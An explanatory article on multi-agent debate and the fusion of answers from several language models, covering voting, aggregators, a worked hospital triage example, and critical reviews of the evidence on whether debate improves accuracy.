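# Adversarial fusion of answers from several language models, and whether debate improves them

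## Parallel answers, voting and debate: the basic terms

Adversarial fusion produces one answer from several language models. Agents first answer the same question in parallel, often each from the standpoint of a different field, and then attack and defend one another's answers to reach the final one. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term. Most of the relevant research uses the term multi-agent debate, which also has no widely accepted definition, according to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies.

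The idea comes from courts, review panels and scientific groups, which make people defend their claims on the theory that criticism exposes mistakes they would have missed on their own. But discussion can also lead a committee to agree on an error. The central question about adversarial fusion is whether confrontation makes language models' answers more accurate or only makes the models agree.

### Agents, sampling and personas

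van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code that builds the prompts, calls the model, processes its output and keeps track of where things stand. Such agents may browse the web or run programs. Debate needs much less. For present purposes an agent is one run of a language model with its own prompt and its own record of the conversation. Three agents can be three different models, but in about four fifths of the approaches that Motger and colleagues catalogued, all the agents in a debate run on the same one.

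Copies of one model can give different answers because the model chooses its words partly at random. To write each token (a word or a piece of a word), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token, which is called sampling. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising the number e to each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, so about one run in three continues with something other than "cat". The chosen word becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next step, so one different word early on can change the reasoning that follows.

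A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting it to a probability. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to nearly 0.9, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about one half. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes two further settings that remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable ones up to a chosen total probability. If the model always takes the top-scoring token, identical copies with identical prompts should produce the same text, so there would be little point in asking three of them.

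Agents can also differ because their prompts differ. A persona is a set of characteristics that a developer gives an agent, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the question. Motger and colleagues sort these characteristics into background, personality and stance. Background includes domain perspective. For example, if the question is whether a hospital may treat a confused patient who refuses, a developer might prompt one agent to answer as a clinician and another as a lawyer, leaving each free to reach either conclusion. An agent given a stance must argue for an assigned conclusion, whatever answer it would otherwise have given.

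Some developers write the personas by hand, while others have a model generate them for each task, as Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) did in *Voting or Consensus?* with panels of three experts. Either way, the persona changes the model's instructions but not its parameters, so a "clinician" and a "lawyer" running on one model have the same training.

### From many answers to one

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. Despite the name, the winner doesn't need more than half the votes. If four agents out of ten answer 160 and the other six give six different numbers, 160 wins. Kaesberg and colleagues also describe ballots on which agents rank the candidate answers, approve as many as they like, or divide up to 25 points among them. Under a consensus rule, the agents keep discussing until a required share of them accept one solution.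 That share may be more than half, more than two thirds, or all.

Voting can be done with a single model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which independently samples many step-by-step solutions from one model with one prompt (40 in the paper's main runs), discards the reasoning and counts the final answers. The argument for it is that a hard problem often has several valid routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to scatter over many wrong ones. Where that holds, the right answer gets the most votes. Where most samples make the same tempting mistake, the vote selects that wrong answer.

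A vote also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Two page-long legal opinions will almost never be identical. Wang and colleagues therefore limited their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, though they noted that it could extend to open text given a good measure of whether two texts agree.

For open text, the usual tool is an aggregator, a model that reads all the answers and either picks one or writes a new one. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) treats these as separate operations. The distinction matters because an aggregator that picks can do no better than the best answer it is given, while one that writes can combine parts of several answers into a text that differs from all of them. It can therefore repair answers that are all partly wrong, but it can also introduce an error that no agent made. The aggregator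 instructions printed in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) allow for both operations. The aggregator, which has no access to the true answer, is told to identify the most reliable solution among several independent attempts, and to assemble a corrected one from verified parts only if no single attempt is reliable throughout.

Researchers often call an aggregator a judge when it decides between answers. Motger and colleagues use the word for any single agent that produces the final decision, whether by naming a winner, combining the arguments or declaring that the agents have reached consensus.

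### The standard debate protocol

A simple majority vote, self-consistency and an aggregator can all work with agents that never see one another's answers. In multi-agent debate, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Most later studies start from the version introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023), which reported better answers than those from a single agent or a plain vote.

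1. Several agents, as a rule copies of one model, receive the same question and answer it independently, with their reasoning.
2. The program collects the answers and sends each agent the answers of all the others.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer. All of them do this at the same time, so each works from the others' previous answers and not from the ones now being written.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
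5. If the agents still disagree at the end, the program takes the majority answer.

The message in step 2 is short, containing the other agents' solutions followed by a request for an update. Du and colleagues used two wordings. One begins "Based off the opinion of other agents"; the other offers those opinions only "as additional advice", which made the agents keep their own answers for longer and so prolonged the debate. Neither wording gives an agent a side to defend, so any adversarial element comes from criticism the agents produce while comparing solutions.

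A debate round is one pass through steps 2 and 3. Papers number the rounds differently: Du and colleagues label the independent answers round 1, while Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, label them round 0. With zero debate rounds, only steps 1 and 5 remain, and the procedure is a majority vote. Voting is therefore the natural baseline for debate, and any benefit of debate has to appear as a difference between the vote before the first exchange and the vote after the last.

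One of the arithmetic problems that Du and colleagues print as an illustration shows the whole sequence. The question is 3 + 7 × 9 + 19 − 21 × 18. The products are 63 and 378, so the right answer is 3 + 63 + 19 − 378 = −293. Three agents first answer independently:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 378 | −351 | −357 | none (three-way tie) |
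| After one debate round | −293 | −293 | 19 | −293 |

A vote on the first answers ties, because each agent gave a different number, and no tie-breaking rule could help, because all three are wrong. Each agent then reads the other two solutions and works out a new one. Two of them arrive at −293 and the third at 19, so a vote now gives the right answer, −293. Du and colleagues chose the example to show that a group can reach an answer that none of its members had at the start. The example doesn't show how often this happens.

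Other designs vary nearly every step. Agents may speak in turn, so that later speakers react to earlier ones within the same round. Each may read only some of the others' answers, or a summary instead of the full answers. Motger and colleagues counted a procedure as multi-agent debate only if at least two agents discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This definition excludes a single agent criticising its own draft and one agent correcting another that has no chance to reply.

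### Debate among agents and debate before a judge

"Debate" also has an older use in AI research. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, up to a limit, and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game was meant to help people supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated for them to check directly.

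This debate for a judge shares little but its name with the protocol of Du and colleagues, in which the agents are supposed to change their minds and produce the answer themselves. The debaters here argue for opposing answers to the end, and a separate judge who knows less than they do chooses the answer. The debate succeeds if the judge decides correctly more often after hearing them, not if the debaters come to agree. Many systems mix the two, for example by having agents argue tit for tat under a judge who manages the exchange and settles the result, so readers cannot tell from the label "debate" alone what an experiment tested.

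### Accuracy, agreement and independence

Suppose instead that two agents in the arithmetic problem multiply 21 by 18, get 368 instead of 378, and answer −283, while the third correctly answers −293. A vote gives −283. In the debate round, the third agent reads two solutions that match each other and contradict its own, and switches to −283. The group's answer is still wrong, and no agent now gives the correct one. To someone without an answer key, this would look like progress, because a split group has become unanimous.

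Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer is right. Agreement is how often the agents give the same answer, right or wrong. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, while measuring agreement only requires comparing the agents' answers with one another, so agreement can rise without accuracy rising. An agent that reads its peers' answers may change its own because it has found a mistake in it, because it is outnumbered, or because the other solutions sound confident. All of these changes raise agreement, but only the first is reliably related to whether the answer is right. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all agents end with the same wrong answer.

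The third quantity is the independence of the agents' errors, and the value of a vote depends on it. Take three agents who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%, so the vote beats every one of its voters. If they always succeed and fail on the same questions, the vote is right 70% of the time and the second and third agents add nothing. Batra and colleagues express the range between these extremes as a number of effective independent voters. For three agents it is

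n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness across questions. With ρ = 0 the three count as three voters, with ρ = 0.5 as one and a half, and with ρ = 1 as one.

This number can fall even when debate improves the answers. If a single correct agent always persuaded the other two, all three would be right or wrong together, and n would drop to 1 while accuracy rose. However, agreement among the agents would then be weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Three agents who reached −293 separately provide much stronger evidence for it than one who reached it and two who went along. n is therefore of little use for judging whether a debate went well unless accuracy is also considered.

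Debate is hard to compare fairly with a vote because it takes more computation. With three agents, a simple vote takes three generations and a one-round debate takes six, and the later three use more tokens because each agent must read the others' answers. Researchers therefore compare them on a matched budget, in which both methods use the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens or generations. Even then, a second attempt might help an agent that hasn't read the others' answers. A reflection control tests for this by having the agents revise as many times as in the debate without seeing one another's answers. Any remaining difference between the debate and the control comes from the exchange of answers.

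## How adversarial fusion turns several expert answers into one

In the standard debate protocol, agents read one another's complete answers and write new ones. Developers who want a single recommendation from several fields usually build more structure around that exchange. A full pipeline has six stages:

1. Choose the perspectives.
2. Have each agent answer separately.
3. Split the answers into individual claims.
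4. Have agents criticise the claims.
5. Let the agents who made the claims defend or revise them.
6. Settle the result by a vote, a judge or a merged text, with or without a record of dissent.

Most working designs skip at least one stage, and some have no confrontation at all.

An invented case can show what each stage does. A hospital is deciding whether to adopt a triage tool, a program that reads the symptoms and vital signs of people arriving at the emergency department and flags those who may be critically ill. It puts the question to three agents: a clinician, a lawyer and a statistician. All three receive the supplier's test report, the hospital's own records and the draft contract, which contain these facts:

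- The tool flags 90% of critically ill patients and 10% of everyone else.
- Of every 1,000 people who arrive, 20 are critically ill, and the triage nurses now recognise 15 of them.
- If the tool misses a critically ill patient, the hospital bears the liability.

### Choosing perspectives and answering separately

The choice of perspectives matters because the later stages mostly work on what the first answers contain. No agent on the hospital's panel represents the triage nurses, who would have to deal with the tool's false alarms, so the panel will consider that problem only if an agent with another role happens to raise it. A larger panel includes more perspectives but costs more to run, and some of its agents may have little to say about the question.

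*Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) describes Meta Council, a system with a library of more than 100 expert personas. Each persona includes an analysis method of a dozen or more steps, decision criteria, and an instruction to look for points on which other experts might disagree. Most panels also have a safety officer, an agent that looks only for risks and has twice the usual weight. The safety officer cannot overrule the others, but the whole run stops if it fails to answer.

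Detailed personas don't guarantee different answers. When Liu ran five of them on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, all five chose the same option on 19 of 20 multiple-choice questions. On medical and policy questions, weighting the agents by expertise did slightly worse than weighting them equally. These results don't show whether a persona supplies knowledge that the model would not otherwise use.

When the agents answer separately, one agent's mistake can't spread to the others before they have committed to their own answers. Liu makes every agent fill in the same form, which makes the answers easier to compare. Each agent gives a recommendation, a confidence between 0 and 1, the main considerations, the risks, and where it might be wrong. The confidence figure can be unreliable. On 20 questions from mixed fields, the most confident agent reported an average confidence of 0.89 but was right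 half the time.

The hospital's three agents answer as follows:

- The clinician recommends adoption. Nine in ten of the patients the tool flags will be critically ill, so a doctor should see every one of them at once.
- The statistician also recommends adoption. Out of 20 critically ill patients, the tool would find 18, and the nurses now find 15.
- The lawyer advises against signing the contract, because it leaves the hospital liable for the tool's misses.

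### Splitting answers into claims

A complete answer is hard to attack or defend because it mixes facts, predictions and advice. The clinician, for example, could be right to recommend adoption but wrong about the reason. Once the answers are split into pieces, a critic can point to a wrong sentence, and the final answer can keep the rest.

A model usually does the splitting. The merging prompt in *MAVEN* (2026) instructs it to list what all the drafts agree on, where they contradict one another, and what useful information appears in only one of them. This sorting can go wrong if the model compares the conclusions and ignores the reasons for them. The clinician and the statistician both recommend adoption, so a careless model would list their answers as consensus and never examine the clinician's false premise. It would also list the lawyer's advice as a contradiction, although the lawyer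 disputes nothing the other two said about the tool.

For the hospital, a careful split looks like this:

| Claim | Agent | Result of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten flagged patients will be critically ill | Clinician | False on the supplier's own figures |
| The tool would find 18 of 20 critically ill patients, against 15 now | Statistician | Correct if the supplier's test patients resemble the hospital's |
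| The contract leaves the hospital liable for missed patients | Lawyer | Correct |
| The hospital should adopt the tool | Clinician, statistician | Advice; depends on what the hospital wants to achieve |
| The hospital should not sign the contract | Lawyer | Advice; depends on how much liability it will accept |

### Criticism, and what the critic asks for

The statistician attacks the clinician's first claim with a calculation. Among 1,000 arrivals, the tool flags 18 of the 20 critically ill patients and 98 of the other 980, so only about 16% of the 116 flagged patients are critically ill. The clinician has confused the share of critically ill patients whom the tool flags with the share of flagged patients who are critically ill. The correction changes the plan, because doctors would get 116 flagged patients per 1,000 arrivals instead of the 20 or so the clinician expected.

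Confrontation is best suited to this kind of conflict, because the error is specific and any agent can confirm the correction from documents they all have, however persuasive the critic is. A vote on the recommendations would have missed the error, since the clinician and the statistician supported the same recommendation.

Designers have to decide who criticises and what the critic may demand. In AdversarialMAS, a 2026 design, one agent writes an answer, a second looks for faults in it, and a third revises it, over three cycles. It has no parallel experts. Kalra and Gupta tested it in *Enhancing Multi-Agent LLM Output Quality Through Adversarial Critique* on 15 prompts about startup strategy, research proposals and software design, with Llama 3.1 8B in every role. An unnamed model graded the results from 1 to 5. AdversarialMAS averaged 4.19, compared with 4.13 for self-refinement, in which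 the model criticises its own draft, and 4.00 for a single answer. On software design, self-refinement scored higher than AdversarialMAS, 4.40 to 4.30.

The lead of 0.06 over self-refinement is too small to show that a separate critic helps. The grader also seems to have been insensitive to differences in quality, since it gave both the single answers and a pipeline of cooperating agents an average of exactly 4.00 in all three fields. The critic checked for completeness and consistency, which overlap with the completeness and coherence that the grader scored, so the revisions may have raised the scores without making the plans sounder.

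Kanamarlapudi and K (2026), in *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*, ran a larger comparison. They tested 12 arrangements of agents on eight software-design tasks, from a link shortener to an order-processing system, with five repetitions of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs. Three models, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded them from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities, and the two Claude models had four fifths of the weight. These are some of the results:

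| Arrangement | Score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One design; the critic demands rewrites | 4.64 | $0.43 |
| One design; a different model reviews it | 4.61 | $0.27 |
| One design; three specialists review it | 4.55 | $0.18 |
| One design; no review | 4.51 | $0.08 |
| One design; the same model reviews it | 4.49 | $0.42 |
| One design; the critic accepts or rejects it | 4.43 | $0.20 |
| Debate, with a judge writing the result | 4.35 | $0.15 |
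| Three designs; merged with a scoring guide | 4.33 | $0.34 |
| Three designs; plain merge | 3.75 | $0.34 |

The two adversarial critics differ mainly in their instructions. When the first rejected a design, the writer added paragraphs without changing its structure, and the result scored below an unreviewed design. The second critic plays a senior architect with no patience for textbook answers and has six grounds for rejection. The writer is told to rewrite any rejected section from scratch. This raised the score from 4.43 to 4.64. Kanamarlapudi and K credit the improvement entirely to the prompt, but the rewriting version also cost twice as much per run, so extra work may explain part of it.

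In three quarters of the runs, the demanding critic never accepted the design, and the process stopped at its five-round limit. Such a critic can prompt revisions, but its verdict is weak evidence of whether a design is good enough. In the hospital case, an equally demanding critic might keep rejecting the statistician's estimate even after it was correct.

Grading by models weakens this result considerably. Kanamarlapudi and K write that all three graders put the demanding critic first, but in their table only Opus does. The other two give their highest scores to review by a different model, and one of them, GPT-OSS, was the reviewer in that arrangement. The graders agreed well about which designs were bad and much less about which were best. The best arrangement beat the unreviewed design by just 0.12 points. No engineer assessed the designs or tried to build from them. The reported total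 of 520 runs also doesn't match the design of the experiment, since 12 arrangements, eight tasks and five repetitions make 480. The comparison is decent evidence that the critic's instructions change how other models rate a design, but it doesn't establish that the designs would work better.

### Rebuttal and revision

Critics make mistakes too. Suppose the lawyer objects that the supplier never tested the tool on children. The clinician can answer that this hospital sends children elsewhere, but only if the pipeline has a rebuttal stage. If the pipeline goes straight from criticism to revision, the objection stands and the final text includes an unnecessary warning.

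The opposite danger is that an agent gives up a correct claim under pressure. In an experiment in *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers repeated a wrong answer to the model Qwen3.5-4B. The model gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. A developer who leaves an agent's previous answer out of its prompt to save tokens could therefore make it agree with its peers much more often without good reason. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues found in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) that telling agents not to hold back their disagreement increased the gain from discussion.

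*EVINCE* (Chang, 2024) adjusts the tone of the exchange between two models. Each model lists five likely diseases for a patient, with probabilities and arguments. The prompt initially sets "contentiousness" to 0.9 out of 1, which makes the models challenge each other's assumptions. The program lowers this value over later rounds so that they look for common ground. When the exchange stops making progress, the program averages the two lists, giving more weight to the model with the better-rated arguments.

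Chang tested EVINCE on 304 sets of symptoms from a public dataset and scored it against the recorded diagnoses, which are a firmer standard than a model's opinion. GPT-4 alone scored 82.8%, Claude alone 79.5%, and the two together 87.5%. But Chang didn't compare the debate with a plain average of the two models' first lists, or with GPT-4 given as many attempts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of arguing from the effect of having a second opinion. Chang also measured growing agreement between the models, but this is hard to interpret because the prompts told them to become more agreeable.

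In one of Chang's cases, the dataset's label was jaundice, but the debate settled on hepatitis C and ranked jaundice fourth. Chang suggests that such disagreements may reveal wrong labels in the data. That is possible, but if agreement with the labels counts as success and disagreement counts as a correction of the labels, no result could count against the method. Both answers could also be right. Hepatitis can cause jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes, so the label may name a symptom of the disease the debate identified.

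The hospital's lawyer and statistician are in a similar position. The statistician objects that the lawyer's advice would leave three more critically ill patients unrecognised per 1,000 arrivals. The lawyer accepts the figure but still advises against signing. The lawyer then objects that the statistician has ignored the liability clause, and the statistician accepts that reading of the contract but still recommends the tool. When two experts accept each other's facts and neither changes their advice, they are probably answering different questions. Here, the statistician is asking whether the tool would find more critically ill patients, while the lawyer is asking whether the hospital should accept these terms.

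There is no error here, so if the program continues the debate until one expert yields, it will discard a correct analysis. It should instead separate the two questions and answer both.

### Resolution by vote, judge or merged text

A vote on the original question gives two to one for adoption, but the result leaves out the liability clause. Separate votes would work better, because all three agents could agree that the tool would find more patients, and the panel could then consider the contract by itself. The result of a vote therefore depends heavily on the wording of the ballot.

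A judge can take reasons into account. Bandi and Harrasse (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-Agent Evaluation of Large Language Models through Iterative Debates*, gave each of two competing answers an advocate and had a judge score the defences over up to four rounds. They tested this on 80 questions for which human experts had chosen their preferred answers. GPT-4o agreed with the experts 84% of the time when it compared the two answers directly, and 91% of the time after hearing the advocates. Adding a jury of other agents lowered the figure to 89%. The result doesn't depend on a model's preferences because people set the standard, but the answer experts prefer is not always the true one. The longer procedure also let the judge consider the answers several more times, which may explain some of the gain.

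A judge's explanation is less trustworthy than its choice. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model picked the higher-scoring proposal but justified the choice with false mathematics. A different problem would arise if a judge had to choose between the hospital's statistician and its lawyer, because it would have to reject one of two sound analyses.

A merged text can keep both, but it can also leave out details. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) describes a merging agent that received three reports, one of which required the project to delete raw data after 97 days and to disguise personal details. The agent wrote a complete and plausible plan that mentioned neither requirement. The lawyer's liability clause could be lost in the same way, because it too appears in only one of three answers.

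Merging did worst of all in the comparison by Kanamarlapudi and K. The plain merge of three independent designs scored 3.75, and a version they call dialectical scored 3.66, both far below a single unreviewed design. The merging model received about 25,000 tokens and wrote around 5,000, so it had to fit three long designs into less space than one of them took up. In one printed example, the merge dropped an entire section on error handling. The experiment shows that merging fails when the output is much too short, and a simple scoring guide raised the score to 4.33, so their conclusion that parallel merging is "fundamentally broken" goes too far. Other tests of merging conflict. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), merged texts lost to a single model's answer 82% of the time, while in *PoTRE* (2026) a merging model recovered between 22% and 41% of the correct answers that a majority had outvoted.

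Liu compared merging with voting inside Meta Council, where the experts never see one another's answers and a separate model combines them. On questions with four options, the running model was Qwen 2.5 7B and the score was the share of correct choices:

| Questions (20 per set) | Most confident expert | Majority vote | Merged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed fields | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| Law | 75% | 55% | 50% |
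| Software engineering | 80% | 75% | 50% |

Liu suggests that many questions in law and engineering depend on one authority or established practice. An expert who knows it will be right and confident, and the other experts' answers then make the combined answer worse. This is plausible, but each set has 20 questions, so one question is worth five percentage points. When Liu repeated the mixed set with five different panels, merging averaged 79% and voting 74%, which reverses their order in the table.

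Liu scored answers to open questions with a program that measures how closely their wording matches a reference answer. Merged answers scored highest in all three fields tested. In medicine, for example, they scored 0.131, compared with 0.083 for the most confident expert. This scoring method avoids the biases of a model grader but is a poor test of truth. A merged text that draws on five experts tends to contain more of the expected words, and changing "adopt" to "do not adopt" would barely affect the score. Liu's statistics are also inconsistent, because the confidence interval for the gain from merging runs from 0.073 to 0.141, while the gains in the accompanying table lie between 0.030 and 0.048. The multiple-choice results are better evidence, and they show no general advantage for merging.

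### Merging without confrontation

Mixture-of-Agents is the best-known method of merging answers without making the agents argue. In the first layer, several models, called proposers, answer the question independently. Each model in the next layer receives the question and all of those answers, then writes a new answer. After one or more of these layers, a single aggregator writes the final text. Its prompt includes a warning that some answers may be biased or wrong. No agent has to attack another's answer, and none can defend its own after a later layer drops part of it. If the hospital used this method, an aggregator might notice the clinician's error, but the procedure would not direct it to look for one.

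Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, tested the method on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0. A grader based on GPT-4 compared each response with one by GPT-4 and estimated its probability of choosing the new one. After a correction for length, a system of six open models in three layers had a win rate of 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, then a leading model.

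Smaller two-layer tests help show where the gain comes from. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat won 43.9% of its comparisons when it worked alone, 47.8% when it rewrote a single earlier answer, 56.7% when it merged six of its own answers, and 61.3% when it merged one answer from each of six different models. The largest gain therefore came from taking more samples of one model, and using different models added less. The grader's rankings of models closely match those of human raters, so these results probably reflect which answers people prefer. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, since a rater may prefer a fuller answer without checking it.

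OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models from many developers, launched a service called Fusion in June 2026 that follows a similar plan. In the company's announcement, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas explains that a panel of models answers a question in parallel, each with access to web search. A judge model then lists the answers' points of consensus, contradictions, gaps, unique insights and blind spots, and a final model writes the answer from that analysis. The panel models never see this critical comparison and cannot reply to it.

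Thomas reports results on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.8% by itself. A panel of two runs of Opus 4.8, with Opus 4.8 also writing the final answer, scored 65.5%, a gain of 6.7 points without a second model. Replacing one of the two runs with GPT-5.5 raised the score by another 2.1 points, to 67.6%.

Thomas takes this to mean that much of the benefit comes from the merging step itself, and notes that two runs of one model search differently and find different sources. Both probably contribute. The panel also got at least two rounds of research and an extra round of writing, while the single model got one of each. Thomas doesn't report how well Opus 4.8 would do if it researched for longer or revised its own report. Like the Mixture-of-Agents figures, the result suggests that much of what a panel appears to gain from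 its variety comes from extra sampling.

A panel of different models can do worse than repeated runs of one good model. In one test, *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) combined the models' outputs arithmetically. Five runs of Gemma 4 31B reached 71.1%, while one run of each of five models reached 60.5%.

The Fusion scores come from a company promoting its own product, and a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did the grading. It checked each report against about 39 specific criteria, some of which subtract points for errors, which is a more definite task than choosing a favourite. But according to the announcement, DRACO's developers found that changing the grader could move scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of systems stayed stable.

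The scores of individual models were less stable than that suggests. Two weeks earlier, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reported a score of 40.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 60.3% in June on the same benchmark with the same grader. As a result, the lead of a panel of three cheaper models over its best member shrank from about 22 points to about 4, even though the June panel used a stronger merging model, Opus 4.8. The May version also reports that adding a third model to a panel of two left the overall score almost unchanged, because results improved in academic research but worsened in general knowledge.

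### Keeping a record of dissent

Many merging prompts remove disagreements that remain unresolved at the end of the pipeline. One in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) tells the aggregator to leave out a disputed claim or mark it as uncertain. Another, in *Thomson* (2026), tells the merging model to answer as if it were addressing the task directly, without mentioning the answers it has read. That makes sense for a chatbot, where remarks about combining two responses would confuse the user. But a hospital manager who received such a text could not tell whether the panel had agreed.

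Merging models may also describe agreement that never occurred. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, simulated a crisis committee in 90 runs and measured what share of the merged report's sentences followed from the debate record. On average, 29% did when the conflict was severe and 18% when it was mild. They then added an auditing model, which returned unsupported sentences to the writing model for up to three attempts. This raised the averages to 62% and 59%. The program replaced any report still below 95% with a "divergence report" listing the unresolved claims. It did so in 75% of the severe cases and 60% of the mild ones.

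The setup exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the writer's instructions pushed for consensus and gave it no way to report that there was none. The percentages also depend on which model does the auditing. When Masłowski and Chudziak used the writer's own model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the auditor, it approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time, while a stronger model rejected most of the same texts. The auditor also checks texts only against the debate record, so it would have passed the clinician's claim that nine in ten flagged patients are critically ill if nobody had challenged it.

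Masłowski and Chudziak also showed debates and reports to 33 people, mostly students and graduates. In the case of complete deadlock, three quarters judged the divergence report more faithful to the evidence than the invented compromise, and trust averaged 3.27 out of 5 for the report and 2.45 for the compromise. Across the study, two thirds found the unchecked reports more fluent. Meta Council likewise reserves a section of its final document for dissent, listing each dissenter's name, weight and confidence. The section's practical value is still unknown, because Liu's measure of how often the dissenters were right stayed near zero in every experiment, which Liu attributes to the difficulty of scoring free text.

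For the hospital, a final answer with a record of dissent would begin with all three agents' conclusion that, if the supplier's figures hold, the tool would find 18 of every 20 critically ill patients, compared with the 15 that nurses find now. It would include the clinician's correction and a new plan, in which a nurse examines each flagged patient again before calling a doctor. It would then give the lawyer's advice not to sign unless the supplier accepts part of the liability, and leave the hospital's managers to decide how much liability to accept in order to find three more of every 20 patients.

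## The view that confrontation corrects errors

The case for confrontation is that criticism should dislodge wrong answers more often than right ones. A wrong answer to a calculation contains at least one false step, and if a critic finds it, anyone can redo the step and see the mistake. A critic of a right answer has to invent a fault, which shouldn't survive a check. Each round of debate should therefore leave more agents with the right answer.

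On this view, debate can recover a correct answer that only one agent in three has found. A vote would discard that answer, however good the reasons for it, because a vote counts only conclusions. In a debate, the other two agents read the reasons and can change their answers.

Du and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, which makes 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. One agent answers 595 and another answers 225. After reading the first agent's solution, the second corrects the number of rubies to 140 but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and answers 560. After one more exchange, it answers 595. The intermediate answer of 560 suggests that the agent was reworking the problem, since copying would have produced 595 at once. It is less clear whether the agent reworked the problem before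 its final answer, because it only says it agrees with the other solution and shows no calculation.

### The first experiments

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, debating for two rounds. They used 100 arithmetic expressions, 100 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 300 chess positions, the biographies of 524 computer scientists, and 100 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. In a further chess task, the models only had to give a legal move.

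| Task | One answer | One answer, revised alone | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (% right) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (% right) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess, strength of move | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (% of facts) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| MMLU (% right) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Chess, legal move (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

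Debate came first on all six tasks. With only 100 questions, its four-point lead over the vote on GSM8K could easily be chance. Its lead of almost 13 points in arithmetic is much less likely to be chance.

Several baselines are missing, however. Du and colleagues left the vote out of the factual tasks because the responses were hard to compare. Biographies are, but MMLU answers are single letters and could have been counted. Where they did include a vote, it counted three answers, while the debate used at least six generations. They also ran no reflection control with three agents. In arithmetic, a single agent gained five points by revising its own answer, so second attempts probably explain part of debate's lead.

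The second of these gaps affected the GSM8K result. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same model, three agents and two rounds. Debate did slightly better than a vote among three answers but significantly worse than a vote among as many answers as the debate had generated. The GSM8K result is therefore no longer evidence that confrontation corrects errors, though the arithmetic result, where the gain was much larger, might still be.

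Du and colleagues also tried varying the agents' personas and the models behind them. Telling the agents to answer as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised the MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%, a difference of about three questions. On 20 GSM8K problems, Google's Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two solved 17 in debate. On one of these problems, about a download that restarts partway through, both models began with wrong answers. ChatGPT then combined its own correct figure for the time already lost with Bard's correct figure for a full download. The view predicts this kind of repair, but a gain of three problems out of 20 over ChatGPT alone can't show how common it is.

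Two other early designs arranged the debaters differently. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, assigned debaters to opposite sides under a judge to prevent a model from simply keeping its first answer. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, put different models at a "round table" and weighted their votes by confidence. Such a group could beat each of its members simply because each model can answer some questions that the others can't, so the fair baseline is a vote among the same models.

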